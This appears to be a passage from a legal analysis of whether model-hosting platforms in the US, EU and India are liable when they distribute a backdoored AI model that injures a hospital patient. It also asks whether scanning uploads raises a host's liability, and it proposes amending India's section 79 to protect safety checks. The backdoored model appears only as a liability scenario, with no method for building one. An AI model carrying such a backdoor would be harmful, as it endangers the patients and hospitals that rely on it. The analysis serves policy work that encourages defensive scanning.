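It is unclear whether section 230 would make a private hub immune for a backdoored model. The university provided the weights, so they look like somebody else's information. The patient would reply that he is complaining about a dangerous tool and a careless scan, not a publication. Federal appeals courts have allowed some claims of this kind. In *Barnes v. Yahoo* (2009), the court let a woman continue with a claim that Yahoo had broken its promise to remove false profiles of her. In *Doe v. Internet Brands* (2016), section 230 didn't bar a claim that a website had failed to warn users about a danger it knew of. A host that learned about the backdoor and didn't warn the hospital could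 face a similar claim.

### Whether checking uploads increases liability

Lawyers sometimes advise a host not to inspect artefacts too closely, so that it doesn't learn of problems or make promises it could be accused of breaking. If that advice is right, the law discourages the checks that would protect users.

Each legal system gives some support to the argument that checking uploads can increase a host's liability. Under section 79 of India's Information Technology Act, approving an upload may count as selecting it, which could end the host's exemption. In the EU, a check can give the host knowledge of illegal content, and the host loses its exemption if it then doesn't act. In the United States, the Coast Guard would have faced no claim over the failed lighthouse in *Indian Towing* if it had never built one. *Berkovitz* also gives an agency a reason to write "may scan" in its rules instead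 of "must scan", because the immunity for discretionary decisions doesn't cover breaking a mandatory rule.

Lawmakers have also tried to remove the incentive for hosts not to look for illegal content. Article 7 of the Digital Services Act prevents a host from losing its liability exemption solely because it looks for such content. Section 230 goes further and generally protects private hosts whether or not they moderate. India's 2021 rules protect intermediaries that voluntarily remove certain kinds of harmful content, but they don't clearly cover the initial decision to approve content.

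Checks also prevent some of the injuries that lead to lawsuits. Suppose a host checks nothing, and courts would hold it liable for a small share of the harm from bad files. If it then introduces checks that stop a fraction *s* of that harm, its expected bill rises only if its chance of being held liable for the rest goes up by a factor of more than

1/(1 − *s*)

If checks stop 80% of the harm, the host's chance of being held liable would have to rise more than fivefold to leave it worse off. If they stop only 10%, an increase of about 11% would be enough. The calculation ignores the cost of the checks and of defending lawsuits, but it shows why making strong promises about weak checks is bad for a host.

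The claim that vetting increases liability is therefore partly right, but the added risk comes mostly from what a host promises about its checks, or from ignoring the results, rather than from the checking itself. A host whose scanner raises alerts that nobody reads can be worse off than a host with no scanner. The risk is much lower for a host that describes its checks accurately, writes rules its staff can follow and acts on what it finds.

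The legal gap for public hosts is clearest in India, because AIKosh approves every upload in advance and it is unclear whether doing so forfeits the safe harbour. Parliament could fix this with a short amendment to section 79, modelled on Article 7, so that checking an upload for safety doesn't count as selecting it. The patient could still sue AIKosh for ignoring a warning, but AIKosh would no longer have a legal reason to avoid safety checks.
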